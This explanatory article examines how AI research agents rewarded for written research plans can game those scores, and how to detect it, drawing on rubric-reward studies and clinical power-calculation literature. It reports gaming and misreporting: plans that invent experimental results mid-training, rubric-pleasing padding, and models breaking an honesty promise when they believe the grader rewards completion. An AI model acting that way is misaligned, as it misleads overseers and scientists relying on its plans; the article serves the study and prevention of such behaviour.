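# How research agents can game rewards for proposals and protocols, and how to detect it

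## Why reward a plan, and what the reward then pays for

A research agent is an AI system that proposes, and often carries out, scientific or machine-learning studies. Its developers can reward it for what its studies find or for its plans. A plan is a proposal or protocol that the agent writes before any results exist. It sets out a study's question, hypothesis, design, sample size, analysis and budget. A grader, which can be a person or a model, gives the plan a number called its plan score. Developers use plan scores to train agents to write high-scoring kinds of plan more often, and to choose among existing plans or agents.

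The idea of judging a study by its plan comes from a reform of scientific publishing that predates research agents. The reasons for that reform explain both why plan scores are appealing and why they cause problems.

### Paying for results

Most journals decide whether to publish a study after seeing its results, and they prefer clear, novel, positive ones. *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes the resulting conflict for researchers, who are taught to keep their wishes from influencing the data but whose careers depend on what the data show. They can escape this conflict by trying many analyses and reporting the one that worked, which is p-hacking, or by rewriting the hypothesis afterwards so that it seems to have predicted the result. The simplest option is to leave a disappointing study unpublished. Much of this filtering happens before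 any editor sees a manuscript. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a study by Franco and colleagues in which researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up a strong result than a null one, and strong results were 40 points more likely to be published.

Results-blind review removes the incentive to get positive results, because reviewers judge a study without knowing what it found. In one version, the authors have already run the study and withhold the findings until the journal has decided. Reviewers see the study too late to improve its design, and the authors may have p-hacked before submitting. A Registered Report addresses both problems by moving the review before data collection.

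A Registered Report is reviewed in two stages. At Stage 1 the authors submit their question, theory, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, then revise them in response to reviewers' criticisms. If the journal is satisfied, it grants in-principle acceptance, a commitment to publish the study whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan and interpret the evidence fairly. The authors then collect the data. At Stage 2 they submit the full article, and the reviewers check whether the study followed its plan and whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. The reviewers may not reconsider whether the hypothesis or the methods were justified.

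Registered Reports seem to do much of what their inventors hoped. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports in psychology and 152 ordinary articles. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports. Some of that gap may exist because authors who are guaranteed publication test riskier hypotheses, or because careful authors are more likely to choose the format. Syed and Frankenhuis (2025), in *Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports*, point out that no study has yet ruled out these explanations. A scoping review for a psychology conference, SIPS's *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), also found limited evidence and added that the benefits may depend on the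 quality of the reviewing.

Registered Reports cannot remove the wish to be published. When Chambers and Tzavella wrote, the Stage 2 rejection rate was zero at three journals where Chambers handled Registered Reports, so in practice authors secure publication at Stage 1, with the plan. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz argues that preregistration, the filing of a study's plan before the study starts, has a related problem. Careers still depend on novel findings, so researchers can look for a design likely to yield one and register that design, which Maziarz calls pre-hacking. The argument fits Registered Reports less well, because the journal commits itself before anyone has a finding to call novel. But it shows that gaming can shift to the design once the analysis is fixed.

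### Why score an agent's plans

Rewarding a research agent for its plans avoids having to run every study it proposes. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write research plans, using 6,872 goals from machine-learning papers and a method that compares eight plans for each goal. Rewarding results instead would have required running about 55,000 studies for a single pass through the goals. The researchers also note that real-world trial and error would waste resources and raise ethical concerns, especially early in training, when many plans are bad, and that medicine has no simulator accurate enough to replace it.

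The other reason to reward the plan, and the one that motivated the journal reformers, is that rewarding positive findings encourages p-hacking. An agent rewarded this way would have the same incentive as a human researcher and far more opportunities, since, as Chauhan observes, it can generate and evaluate thousands of hypotheses before the slow corrections of human science (failed replications, retractions) catch up.

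The grader usually works from a rubric, a list of criteria that it marks as met or not met. If the criteria carry equal weight, a plan that meets seven out of ten scores 0.7. This resembles Stage 1 review, but the resemblance can mislead because a plan score on its own has no Stage 2. There is no finished study to compare with the plan. Even human authors, who expect readers to make that comparison, depart from what they registered. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports an analysis of 92 published papers from preregistered studies or Registered Reports that used EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Only 15 of the papers had fully kept to their plans.

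### What a plan score contains

For any one plan, the score has three parts:

S = Q + B + e

Q is the plan's true quality, meaning how good the study would be if a competent team carried it out. B is grader bias, the amount by which this grader systematically overrates or underrates plans of this kind. e is noise, which varies from one grading to the next and averages out to zero. Averaging ten gradings of the same plan by the same grader reduces the noise but not the bias.

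*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways bias can enter. The grader may credit a criterion that the text does not meet, or it may apply every criterion correctly while the rubric omits something that matters. A better grader helps with the first problem but does little for the second.

A small invented example shows what optimisation does to these terms. Suppose an agent has 100 units of effort for each plan and divides them between the design and the presentation. Effort x on the design produces true quality of 6√x. Effort y on presentation adds nothing to the study, but this grader likes it, and it produces bias of 8√y. (The square roots stand for diminishing returns, and the example leaves out noise.)

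| Effort on design | Effort on presentation | True quality Q | Grader bias B | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 96 | 4 | 59 | 16 | 75 |
| 64 | 36 | 48 | 48 | 96 |
| 36 | 64 | 36 | 64 | 100 |

The bottom row shows the highest score the agent can reach. Moving the first four units of effort from design to presentation lowers quality by about one point and raises the score by fifteen, so an observer would hardly call it gaming. The last step in the table raises the score by four points and lowers quality by twelve. If the grader is less easily impressed, so that presentation adds only 3√y, the agent scores highest by putting 80 units into the design. Compared with the bottom row, the plan is then better, with quality near 54, but its score is lower, at 67.

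Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove more generally that an agent with a fixed budget of effort puts too little of it into whatever the grader does not evaluate, provided the agent's behaviour depends at least partly on the score. They build on a 1991 model by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, in which employees neglect the tasks that nobody measures. The fixed-budget assumption can fail, because training can also make an agent better at design, in which case Q and B rise together. Something like this probably happened in the experiment by Goel and colleagues, where human experts preferred the trained model's plans overall in 70% of comparisons, but on feasibility in only 36.4%.

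The Goodhart effect, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, occurs when a measure loses its link to what it stood for because someone optimises the measure. Reward hacking is raising the reward without doing better at the task the reward was meant to measure. Some papers define reward hacking more narrowly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), for example, requires that the true objective get worse. Since nobody observes Q directly, researchers check the scores with a second grader. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) treats reward hacking as catering to the judge used in training, and looks for it in the gap between that judge's scores and those of a stronger one. A held-out grader is a stronger or different grader that never supplies the reward. It has biases of its own, so the gap is an estimate of B and can miss whatever both graders overlook.

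A Goodhart effect can occur even when no agent games the reward. Suppose the true quality of a pool of plans is normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and scoring adds independent, normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation. A plan that scores 70 then has an expected quality of 60, because on average half of its lead is noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and the remedy is to discount high scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) combines bias and noise into a single discrepancy and shows that the damage depends on how often this discrepancy takes extreme values. If it is normally distributed, the correlation between score and quality among the top plans weakens very slowly as selection gets stricter. If extreme errors are common enough, the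 correlation can turn negative. For such cases, the paper suggests that a score with a correlation of 0.9 to the true goal cannot safely be used to select a group smaller than the top 49%.

Their main results assume that the discrepancy is independent of quality. That assumption fails in the table above, where the agent gives up quality to gain bias. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) works through a case where large discrepancies accompany low quality and harder selection drives the true goal towards zero. This case is more worrying for anyone who trains on plan scores, and discounting the high scores does not fix it.

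### What the misplaced effort looks like

Human researchers also write plans for graders, namely reviewers and funding panels, and four of their habits come up repeatedly in this subject. They overstate statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if that effect exists, usually by assuming a larger effect than the evidence supports. They choose safe or trivial hypotheses, which are hard for reviewers to fault but teach little. They submit polished designs that they don't have the time, money or participants to carry out. Some preregister a study they have already run, which is called PARKing (preregistering after results are known).

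Each habit raises the score at a point the grader cannot easily check. A journal may ask for 90% power, which Chambers and Tzavella give as a typical threshold, but a power calculation is only as reliable as the effect size it assumes.

### How an agent could pick up these habits

An agent that overstates statistical power may have copied the habit, gradually learned it because it scored well, or worked out what the grader checks. The plan can look the same in all three cases, but each leaves different evidence and needs a different remedy.

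Language models learn by imitating human text before anyone rewards them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) give controlled evidence that text alone can shape conduct. They trained models from scratch and varied only the documents about AI systems. The model trained on ordinary text picked the misaligned option in 45% of test scenarios. When about 1% of the text consisted of invented documents about well-behaved AI, that rate fell to 9%, and most of the improvement survived later training. Documents about badly behaved AI are a closer analogy to a literature full of inflated proposals. They raised the rate only to 51%, with no rise on scenarios the documents had not covered. It is therefore uncertain how strongly text instils bad habits, and the experiment did not involve research plans.

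Goel and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on reference plans that another model had summarised from published papers. The small model picked up the plans' style, down to the same first word, but the share of rubric criteria it met fell from 12.0% to 3.4%. This is consistent with how a habit learned by imitation should look: it is present before the first reward, resembles the source text, and can persist where it earns no reward.

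A skewed literature does not settle whether agents will report results selectively. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a pair of case studies, seven of eleven people expected the agents to p-hack or cherry-pick. The agents began with the more marketable claims but then dropped them in favour of negative results.

An agent can learn to game a reward without understanding why its answers score well. Training reinforces whatever preceded a high score, including behavior that scored well only because the grader made a mistake. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained models on medical and science questions with a weak grader, its scores kept climbing while those of a held-out panel of three stronger models levelled off. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that, as training went on, more answers included claims to satisfy the rubric, even where the derivation that the question asked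 for was missing. A habit learned this way is rare at the start and grows with training. It also depends on what one particular grader fails to catch, so changing the training grader should change the habit.

The last route is deliberate reasoning about the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from the training run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each further on invented documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. For a late checkpoint,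 the first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

A merely reinforced habit should not change like that, because only the model's belief about the grader had changed. This sensitivity to belief is a more dependable sign to look for than the agent's written reasoning. On tests designed to bring the behaviour out, Højmark and colleagues found explicit reasoning about graders in about 30% of transcripts. But they also cite a monitor of internal activations in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that detected signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. All of this evidence comes from coding and honesty tasks, but the same method could test whether an agent would inflate an effect size because it believes the grader never checks one.

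One route can also reinforce another. Suppose an agent copies the habit of inflating effect sizes from human proposals. If the grader doesn't check effect sizes, the inflated ones will score well, and training will make them more common. To tell how much each route contributed, developers need plans from the model before any plan-score training and from checkpoints during it. With only the finished agent, they can still run the belief test, but they can't tell a copied habit from a rewarded one.

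## Building a plan score and finding its loopholes

Goel and colleagues give the most detailed account of training a model on plan scores. They published their prompts, many individual gradings, and whole plans from different stages of training, so a reader can see how they built the score and where it stopped tracking the quality of the plans.

### From a published paper to a reward

The recipe starts with a paper on completed research. A language model picks out up to three insights that seem new. For each one, it writes a research goal describing the problem before the researchers had the insight, a reference solution summarising what they did, and fifteen criteria for a good plan. A second model cuts each set of criteria to ten by dropping weak or overlapping ones, and keeps only the paper's best combination of goal, solution and criteria. The criteria must concern only the plan, since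 the agent can't run anything.

The agent sees the goal but not the criteria, while the grader sees the goal, the criteria and the reference solution. Grading is therefore easier than planning, because checking whether a plan includes a particular control is easier than thinking of the control. This lets a model give useful grades to plans as good as its own. Goel and colleagues used a frozen copy of the model they were training as the grader, so the grader did not change during training. They argue that self-grading is worth studying because the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to use as a grader.

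The grader begins by listing the plan's weaknesses, a step the researchers added because models of this size were too lenient without it. It then takes the criteria one by one and checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines. That part must:

1. cover everything the criterion asks for
2. explain in detail how to do it
3. have no serious flaw that the plan overlooks
4. justify its choices
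5. cost no more money or effort than necessary
6. raise no ethical problem
7. agree with the rest of the plan.

One violation is enough for the criterion to fail. The reward is then:

reward = (criteria met ÷ criteria in the rubric) − (1 if the plan breaks the format, otherwise 0)

A plan breaks the format if it runs over 750 words or lacks the tags that mark its start and end. A 740-word plan that meets seven of ten criteria scores 0.7. With twenty more words, it would score −0.3, lower than a short plan that meets none of the criteria.

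The training method is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each goal, the model writes eight plans and the grader scores them. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and adjusts the model to make the above-average plans more likely and the others less likely.

With this arithmetic, an undeserved 0.2 given to all eight plans cancels out, but an error that favours one plan does not, and the division can magnify it. Suppose seven plans score 0.5 and the eighth scores 0.6 because the grader wrongly credited one criterion. The eighth plan is then about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. It would be just as far above if it had scored 1.0 by actually meeting five more criteria than the others, so the algorithm reinforces the plan equally strongly in both cases.

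Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which also limits how much the model can exploit its grader. Goel and colleagues left out this penalty. In trials with a smaller model, the plans met 29.7% of criteria without the penalty and 23.3% with it, as graded by Claude-4-Sonnet, a stronger model used as a held-out grader. The researchers also read plans from the unpenalised model and noticed no reward hacking.

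### What the experts preferred

To find out whether the plans had really improved, the researchers recruited 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals. Three experts compared the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes per comparison.

| What the experts compared | Comparisons won by the trained model |
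|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meeting the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clarity of execution | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

Training improved the plans modestly, raising the average overall rating from 7.3 to 7.9 out of ten. When all three experts agreed on which plan was better, they chose the trained model's plan 31 times and the untrained model's twice. The trained model's plans were more thorough, but also more complicated and slightly less clear about what to do. Experts noted that the untrained model's plans were simpler, but often were vague or broke the goal's constraints.

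Goel and colleagues blame the complexity on the grader, which was poor at judging cost. The scoring rule may also have contributed, because the grader checks efficiency separately for the part of the plan that addresses each criterion, and never for the plan as a whole. Ten reasonable parts can all pass even if together they are too much work for the student carrying them out.

A comparison between two versions of the smaller model fits this explanation. One version was trained on the full recipe and the other was trained on only the seven general guidelines. Judge models preferred the full recipe's plans overall in 63.4% of comparisons, but preferred them on feasibility in only 16.2%. The criteria written for each goal seem to have made the plans more thorough but harder to carry out.

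The expert study covered only machine learning. For medicine and other sciences, the researchers relied on three judge models, which disagreed. By Claude-4-Sonnet's grading, training raised the share of rubric criteria met on medical goals from 38.8% to 43.5%. Yet when Claude-4-Sonnet compared whole plans for these goals, it chose the trained model's plan only 28.5% of the time, while the other two judges chose it 60.7% and 69.1% of the time. A higher rubric score therefore doesn't guarantee that even the same judge will consider the plan better.

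### What went wrong in training

The first problem was that plans grew much longer in early runs. According to Goel and colleagues, rubric rewards encourage this because a longer plan is more likely to touch on any given criterion, and because models used as judges tend to favour long answers. They responded with the 750-word limit, which applies only to the final plan, so the model can still reason at any length beforehand.

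With the limit in place, scores from the training grader rose throughout the run. Scores from Claude-4-Sonnet rose with them until about step 120 and then began to diverge. The researchers chose the version from step 100 as their final model.

Both graders at first rated the plans as increasingly specific. After about step 140, only the training grader's ratings for detail kept improving, and the researchers found that the later plans contained more superfluous detail. On cost and effort, the training grader rated the plans as increasingly efficient, while Claude-4-Sonnet rated them as less so. The overall score had concealed this disagreement. The experts who marked the trained model down on feasibility were reading plans from step 100, before the overall scores diverged.

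Claude-4-Sonnet is an unreliable guide to what experts think. It agreed with the expert majority on which of two plans was better overall in only 50% of cases, and on feasibility in 73.3%. The evidence that training made plans too costly is still fairly strong, because experts and the held-out grader agree on this. Step 120 is better read as a rough warning than as the moment when quality began to fall.

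The extra detail included invented results. One published goal is to build a system that corrects the documentation of software tools so that language models can use them better. The step 40 plan describes what the system would do. The step 180 plan also reports that removing the feedback loop cut success by 18–32%, although nobody had built the system. The step 260 plan reports a 34% drop in tool failures over more than 30 million calls, with a p-value. Claude-4-Sonnet judged that the three plans met three, two and one of the ten criteria, respectively.

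The prompt had told the model not to claim any results, but no term in the reward covered that instruction. Goel and colleagues suspect that the training grader wrongly counted the invented numbers as specificity. This example covers only one goal, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour was, but an instruction in the prompt offers little protection when breaking it doesn't lower the reward, or even raises it.

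### Criteria that the question gives away

Some loopholes exist before training begins. If a criterion repeats something the question already says, an agent may get credit for it just by restating that part of the question. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this criterion leakage in *PaperGym*. They measured it by giving a language model each question with its criteria and asking which criteria it could infer directly from the question.

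| Dataset | Criteria inferable from the question |
|---|---|
| PaperGym-20k | 3.7% |
| HealthBench | 11.9% |
| RubricHub Science | 17.4% |
| ResearchQA | 19.2% |
| Goel and colleagues, machine learning | 31.3% |
| Goel and colleagues, other sciences | 34.1% |

Wang and colleagues reduced leakage in their own dataset, PaperGym-20k, by basing the question on each paper's research goal and background, and the reference answer behind the criteria on its method and experimental design.

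In the tool-documentation example, a plan earned a criterion from one grader by paraphrasing the goal. The goal specifies a "fully automated" system, and the first criterion in the hidden rubric requires full automation with no manual intervention. The untrained model's plan states that its framework is fully automated and needs no human annotation, but the plan ranks its proposed corrections with a classifier trained on human-annotated edits. Claude-4-Sonnet credited the criterion, citing the plan's statement. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini-2.5-Pro withheld credit because of the contradiction.

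In that rubric, the first five criteria largely restate the goal and the last five go beyond it. The three graders credited the untrained model's plan with four, two and two criteria, all from the first five. The trained model's plan added a simulator that tries out the tools and records its failures. For this plan, GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini-2.5-Pro also credited a criterion about learning by trial and error. The goal never mentioned trial and error, so the agent could not have met that criterion by restating the goal.

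Leakage is not always a mistake, because somebody has to check that a plan respects the constraints set in the goal. Goel and colleagues included such criteria deliberately, and they also warn the grader in their prompt not to be fooled by a plan that merely claims to satisfy a guideline. The 31.3% is therefore the share of criteria that an agent could try to satisfy by paraphrasing the goal, and how much of that credit it gets depends on the grader.

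The comparison between datasets also has a weakness, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash both wrote PaperGym's criteria and measured the leakage. Wang and colleagues also don't isolate the effect of leakage on training. A model trained on their data won 58.1% of three-way comparisons, against 28.2% for one trained on RubricHub Science, but the two datasets differ in many other ways. In another test, criteria written from the question alone produced a better model than criteria written with the reference answer in view. Separating the sources removes an obvious loophole, but how much it improves the plans is unknown.

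### Rewarding predicted citations

A developer can also train a judge, without a rubric, to predict which ideas other scientists will value. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had far more citations than the other. They trained judges to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts, and the best judge was right 82.7% of the time. Though trained on citations, it also picked the paper with the higher peer-review scores in 88.5% of pairs from a machine-learning conference.

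The researchers then used a smaller judge as the reward for a model that proposes ideas. The model writes several ideas, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. Three strong language models rated the trained model's ideas above the original model's in 81.5% of cases. Training against a judge that was not trained on citation data gave 73.0%, so much of the gain did not depend on citations.

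This reward would give a high score to an idea whose title and abstract resemble those of highly cited papers. That may favour important questions, which rubrics like those above barely cover. It would not reward an adequate sample, a sound control or a realistic budget, because none of these is in the judge's input. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not assess feasibility and that they did not carry out any of the ideas.

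Plan scores may still reward positive findings, even though avoiding this is one reason to adopt them. The judge learned from abstracts of finished papers, and abstracts usually report results. If impressive results attract citations, the judge may have learned to favour them, and an agent could exploit this by writing its proposal as though the study had already succeeded. Nobody has tested this, but the invented results at steps 180 and 260 make it plausible.

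Developers can try to limit how much writing style raises the reward. *TIGER* (2026) trains on one researcher's preferences among ideas. To guard against reward hacking, it combines the preference reward with neutral rewriting and separate quality checks.

### Choices for whoever writes the rubric

Anyone who writes a rubric has to decide whether the agent may see it. Hiding the criteria stops the agent from copying them into the plan, but it can still guess them. It can infer some from the question if they leaked into it, and it can learn the general guidelines from experience, since they are the same for every goal. When Goel and colleagues trained a model only on medical goals, its score on machine-learning goals rose by 15%, so some of what it learned must apply to almost any plan. That could be good research practice or a style that graders like, and the score alone can't show which.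 Hiding criteria works best when they are specific to the goal and the question doesn't reveal them.

A criterion can also test for presence ("The plan includes a control group") or adequacy ("The control group differs from the treated group only in the treatment"). Presence is easier to grade consistently but also easier to fake. In the study by Goel and colleagues, judge models agreed fairly well on whether a plan covered what a criterion asked for, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was mostly below 0.35 for whether the plan justified its choices or overlooked a flaw. Testing for adequacy still seems worth the extra noise. When the researchers dropped the seven guidelines and rewarded the smaller model merely for addressing each criterion, it met 19.8% of criteria by the full standard, against 29.7% with the whole recipe. That test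 favours the whole recipe because it applies the guidelines, which the other version never trained on. But judge models comparing whole plans also preferred the whole recipe, in 69.1% of cases.

An agent's score also depends on how the rubric combines specific criteria with general guidelines. In Goel and colleagues' recipe, an agent that meets a criterion wastefully loses the credit for that criterion, worth 0.1, if the grader notices the waste. Wang and colleagues score the general guidelines separately. Their ten specific criteria share 70% of the reward, or 0.07 each, and the seven guidelines share 30%, or about 0.043 each. An agent that adds a needless experiment to meet one more specific criterion can therefore fail the efficiency guideline and still raise its score.

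A length limit is a simple defence against padding, and PaperGym, whose reward has no term for length, is an example of what can happen without one. Its smallest model was first trained to imitate a copy of itself that could see the rubric, then trained with GRPO on rubric scores. On the machine-learning goals of Goel and colleagues, the GRPO stage raised the model's rubric score from 6.8 to 8.4 out of 100, but its win rate against the untrained model fell from 73.6% to 68.2%, and its win rate on scientific soundness fell from 72.0% to 62.1%. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this decline to reward hacking, in which the model writes longer and more complex answers to match more criteria. This happened even though their dataset had the lowest leakage of all those they measured.

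A length limit doesn't stop an agent from packing more claims into the same space. The step 260 plan, for example, is a dense block of numbered fragments in which the agent also promises fairness audits, a dashboard and support for image tools. A 750-word limit is also too short for a full protocol with exclusion rules, a power calculation and a budget. A developer who needs those could cap each part of the plan separately, so that the agent can't cut the power calculation to make room for extra experiments.

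The remaining choice is whether to subtract points for faults. Most of the seven guidelines already describe faults, but the grader applies them only to the parts of a plan that bear on a criterion. An invented result or a needless experiment elsewhere may not lower the score. A negative criterion applies to the whole plan. For example, it could subtract 0.3 if the plan reports results from a study that nobody has run.

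The deduction for a fault should depend on how often the grader catches it. If invented results gain an agent 0.1 on average and the grader catches them half the time, the deduction has to exceed 0.2 to make inventing them a net loss on average. If the grader catches them one time in ten, it has to exceed 1. Large deductions make false alarms more harmful, for instance when a plan cites real pilot data and the grader mistakes the figures for invented ones. Requiring a source for every reported number would make that mistake less likely, provided the grader can look up the source.

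## Checking claims of statistical power

A grader can recompute a power calculation, unlike most parts of a plan. The arithmetic is seldom the problem, but the result depends on assumptions about data that nobody has collected. The agent chooses those assumptions, and its score depends on the result.

Power is the chance of detecting the assumed effect if it exists, and "detecting" usually means that the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect, falls below 0.05. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each group is:

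n = 2 × (1.96 + z)² ÷ d²

Here d is the assumed effect, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 threshold, and z is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%.

Suppose a plan assumes an effect of 0.5 standard deviations. For 80% power, the formula gives 63 people per group, or 64 after a small correction for having to estimate the standard deviation. If the true effect is 0.25, a study of that size has only about 29% power. Reaching 80% would take about 250 people per group, because halving the effect quadruples the required sample.

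Power can also be expressed in terms of the standard error, which is the typical distance between a study's estimate and the truth. The standard error shrinks as the sample grows. A study has 80% power when the assumed effect is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). With 64 people per group, the standard error is about 0.18, so an effect of 0.5 is 2.8 standard errors and an effect of 0.25 is only 1.4.

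### Reaching 80% on paper

Suppose an agent can afford 64 people per group and its grader requires 80% power. In each invented case below, the plan reports 80%.

| What the plan gets wrong | Actual power |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| The true effect is 0.25 instead of 0.5 | 29% |
| The standard deviation is 25% larger than assumed | 62% |
| The people come from classes of eight, and classmates are alike | 58% |
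| A fifth of the people drop out | 71% |

The assumed effect size has the most influence on a power calculation. *Delta inflation* (Aberegg, Richards and O'Brien, 2010) gives the example of a trial in which half the untreated patients die. To detect a 10-point fall in mortality with 90% power, the trial needs 1,076 patients. Accepting 80% power reduces that to 816, but keeping 90% power and assuming a 15-point fall reduces it to 480. If the true fall is 10 points, the trial of 480 has roughly 60% power, although its protocol reports 90%.

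An assumption about variance can reduce the required sample size nearly as much as one about effect size. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) planned for 500 people per group to have 90% power to detect an effect of 0.15, assuming that other information about the participants would explain half the variation in the outcome. Without that assumption, the formula gives about 930 per group. The assumption may well have been right, but a grader that checked only the effect size would miss it.

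Clustering matters because people who resemble each other add less information than unrelated people. If each class has m people and the correlation between classmates is r, the effective sample is the nominal sample divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. With classes of eight and a correlation of 0.1, 64 people give an effective sample of about 38. Studies of language models have the same problem. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) used 320 registered model calls but reports an effective sample of 16. In a dental-education study, *Generating occlusion clinical cases with large language models*, the researchers calculated that they needed 159 independent observations and generated 162 cases, but they acknowledge that the calculation ignored any dependence among cases from the same session.

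A pilot study can make a large assumed effect look well supported. If the true effect is 0.25, a pilot with 20 people per group will show an effect of 0.5 or more about 21% of the time. An agent that can choose among five such pilots, or five small published studies, has a 70% chance of finding at least one that does. *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) quotes advice from a US health research centre that effect sizes from pilots are too unstable for power calculations.

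### What clinical researchers assumed

Clinical trials show how far human researchers' assumptions are from their results, because each protocol states the effect the investigators hope to detect and the trial then measures the actual effect.

Aberegg and colleagues describe how investigators often do the sample-size calculation backwards. They estimate how many patients they can enrol, set power and significance at the conventional values, and solve for the effect. A team that can enrol 30 people per group would get an assumed effect of 0.72, and would then only have to find a reason to expect an effect that large.

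To check how realistic such predictions were, the researchers collected 38 trials comparing death rates among critically ill adults, all published in five leading medical journals between 1999 and 2009. On average, the investigators had predicted that treatment would cut mortality by 10.1 percentage points, but the observed cut was 1.4 points. Only two trials matched or exceeded their prediction, and only five had given any justification for it.

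The calculations themselves were mostly correct. Aberegg and colleagues had enough information to repeat 27 of them, and for 20 their result was within 10% of the published sample size. A grader that checked only the arithmetic would therefore have passed most of these trials.

The data cannot show why the predictions were so high. Investigators may have worked backwards or been sincerely optimistic, and many of the treatments may not work. Chance is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because the 95% confidence interval excluded the predicted effect in 26 of the 38 trials.

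*A study of target effect sizes in randomised controlled trials* (Rothwell, Julious and Cooper, 2018) examined 107 publicly funded British trials from many areas of medicine. The funder's journal publishes its trials whatever they find, so publication bias cannot have distorted this sample much. The median target effect was 0.30 standard deviations and the median observed effect was 0.11. A trial with 80% power to detect an effect of 0.30 has about 18% power to detect one of 0.11.

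This gap is weaker evidence of overstatement than it looks, because a target isn't always a forecast. If doctors would ignore any benefit smaller than 0.30, designing a trial to detect 0.30 isn't an overstatement, even if the treatment turns out to do less. Rothwell and colleagues recommend that investigators explain how they chose the target and distinguish it from the smallest clinically important difference. About a fifth of the trial reports did not mention any method for choosing the target. Their review informed *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* (Cook, Julious and colleagues, 2018), which also covers how to report the calculation.

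A rubric can apply the same distinction. If the assumed effect is a forecast, the plan should cite evidence for it. If it is the smallest effect worth detecting, the plan should explain why a smaller one would not matter.

### The missing small p-values

The statistician Andrew Gelman has argued that the published record is hard to reconcile with routine claims of 80% power. Having 80% power means that the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors from zero, so if these claims were right, about 31% of all p-values would fall below 0.001. Gelman argues that p-values this small are much rarer. He and his colleagues estimate that only 12–13% of the clinical trials in the Cochrane database of systematic reviews have 80% power to detect the true effect.

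The usual reply is that power depends on the assumed effect. Lakens points out in *Sample Size Justification* that a power analysis cannot aim at the true effect, which is unknown. The analysis guarantees only that the study would probably detect an effect of the stated size. If every study has 80% power for its assumed effect, but only one in five has that effect and the rest have none, about 6% of p-values fall below 0.001, even though every power calculation was correct.

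Gelman answers that funders and applicants treat the assumed effect as plausible, not merely as one that would be interesting if it existed. That seems a fair criticism of grant proposals. For a research agent, however, a shortage of small p-values could mean either that it overstated the power of its studies or that it tested risky hypotheses, which developers who reward plans usually want to encourage.

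### Whether agents overstate power

No published test seems to have measured whether language models inflate power claims when a research plan's score rewards such claims. Researchers have instead tested whether models can calculate a sample size and whether agents choose sensible sample sizes for their own experiments.

Models' sample size calculations for textbook problems were already fairly good in early 2025. Sebo and Wang (2025), in *ChatGPT's performance in sample size estimation*, gave 24 problems to GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the average error was between 3% and 5%. Both models underestimated the sample size more often than they overestimated it. In the first round, GPT-4 gave 16 underestimates and four overestimates. Underestimates help anyone who wants to claim adequate power, but many were short by only one or two people, which could come from leaving out the small correction mentioned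 above.

Real trials were harder. In *Benchmarking and developing large language models using one million clinical trials* (2026), Wang, Lin and colleagues gave models the statistical assumptions from trial protocols and asked for the number of participants. GPT-4o's answers differed from the trials' planned enrollment by an average of 452 people. An earlier version, *Developing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Using One Million Clinical Trials* (2025), reports that no model exceeded 26% accuracy. These models are now old, and the "correct" answers are the numbers past investigators planned, so a model could score well by imitating human overoptimism.

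Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Bench*, tested newer models on a task closer to research. The agents had to find which variables directly caused an outcome, using a limited budget to buy data from a simulated world. Of 3,643 traced errors, most of them made by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 11.2% came from experiments that were properly controlled but too small to settle the question. Limiting how much data an agent could buy at once raised the share of fully correct answers from 21% to 64%. The best limit was 7 units per purchase, close to the 6.58 that the power formula required. Liu and colleagues conclude that the limit helped by imposing a sample size that the agents would not choose for themselves. Some models did not need the limit, and GPT-6 Astra got every answer right in one comparison.

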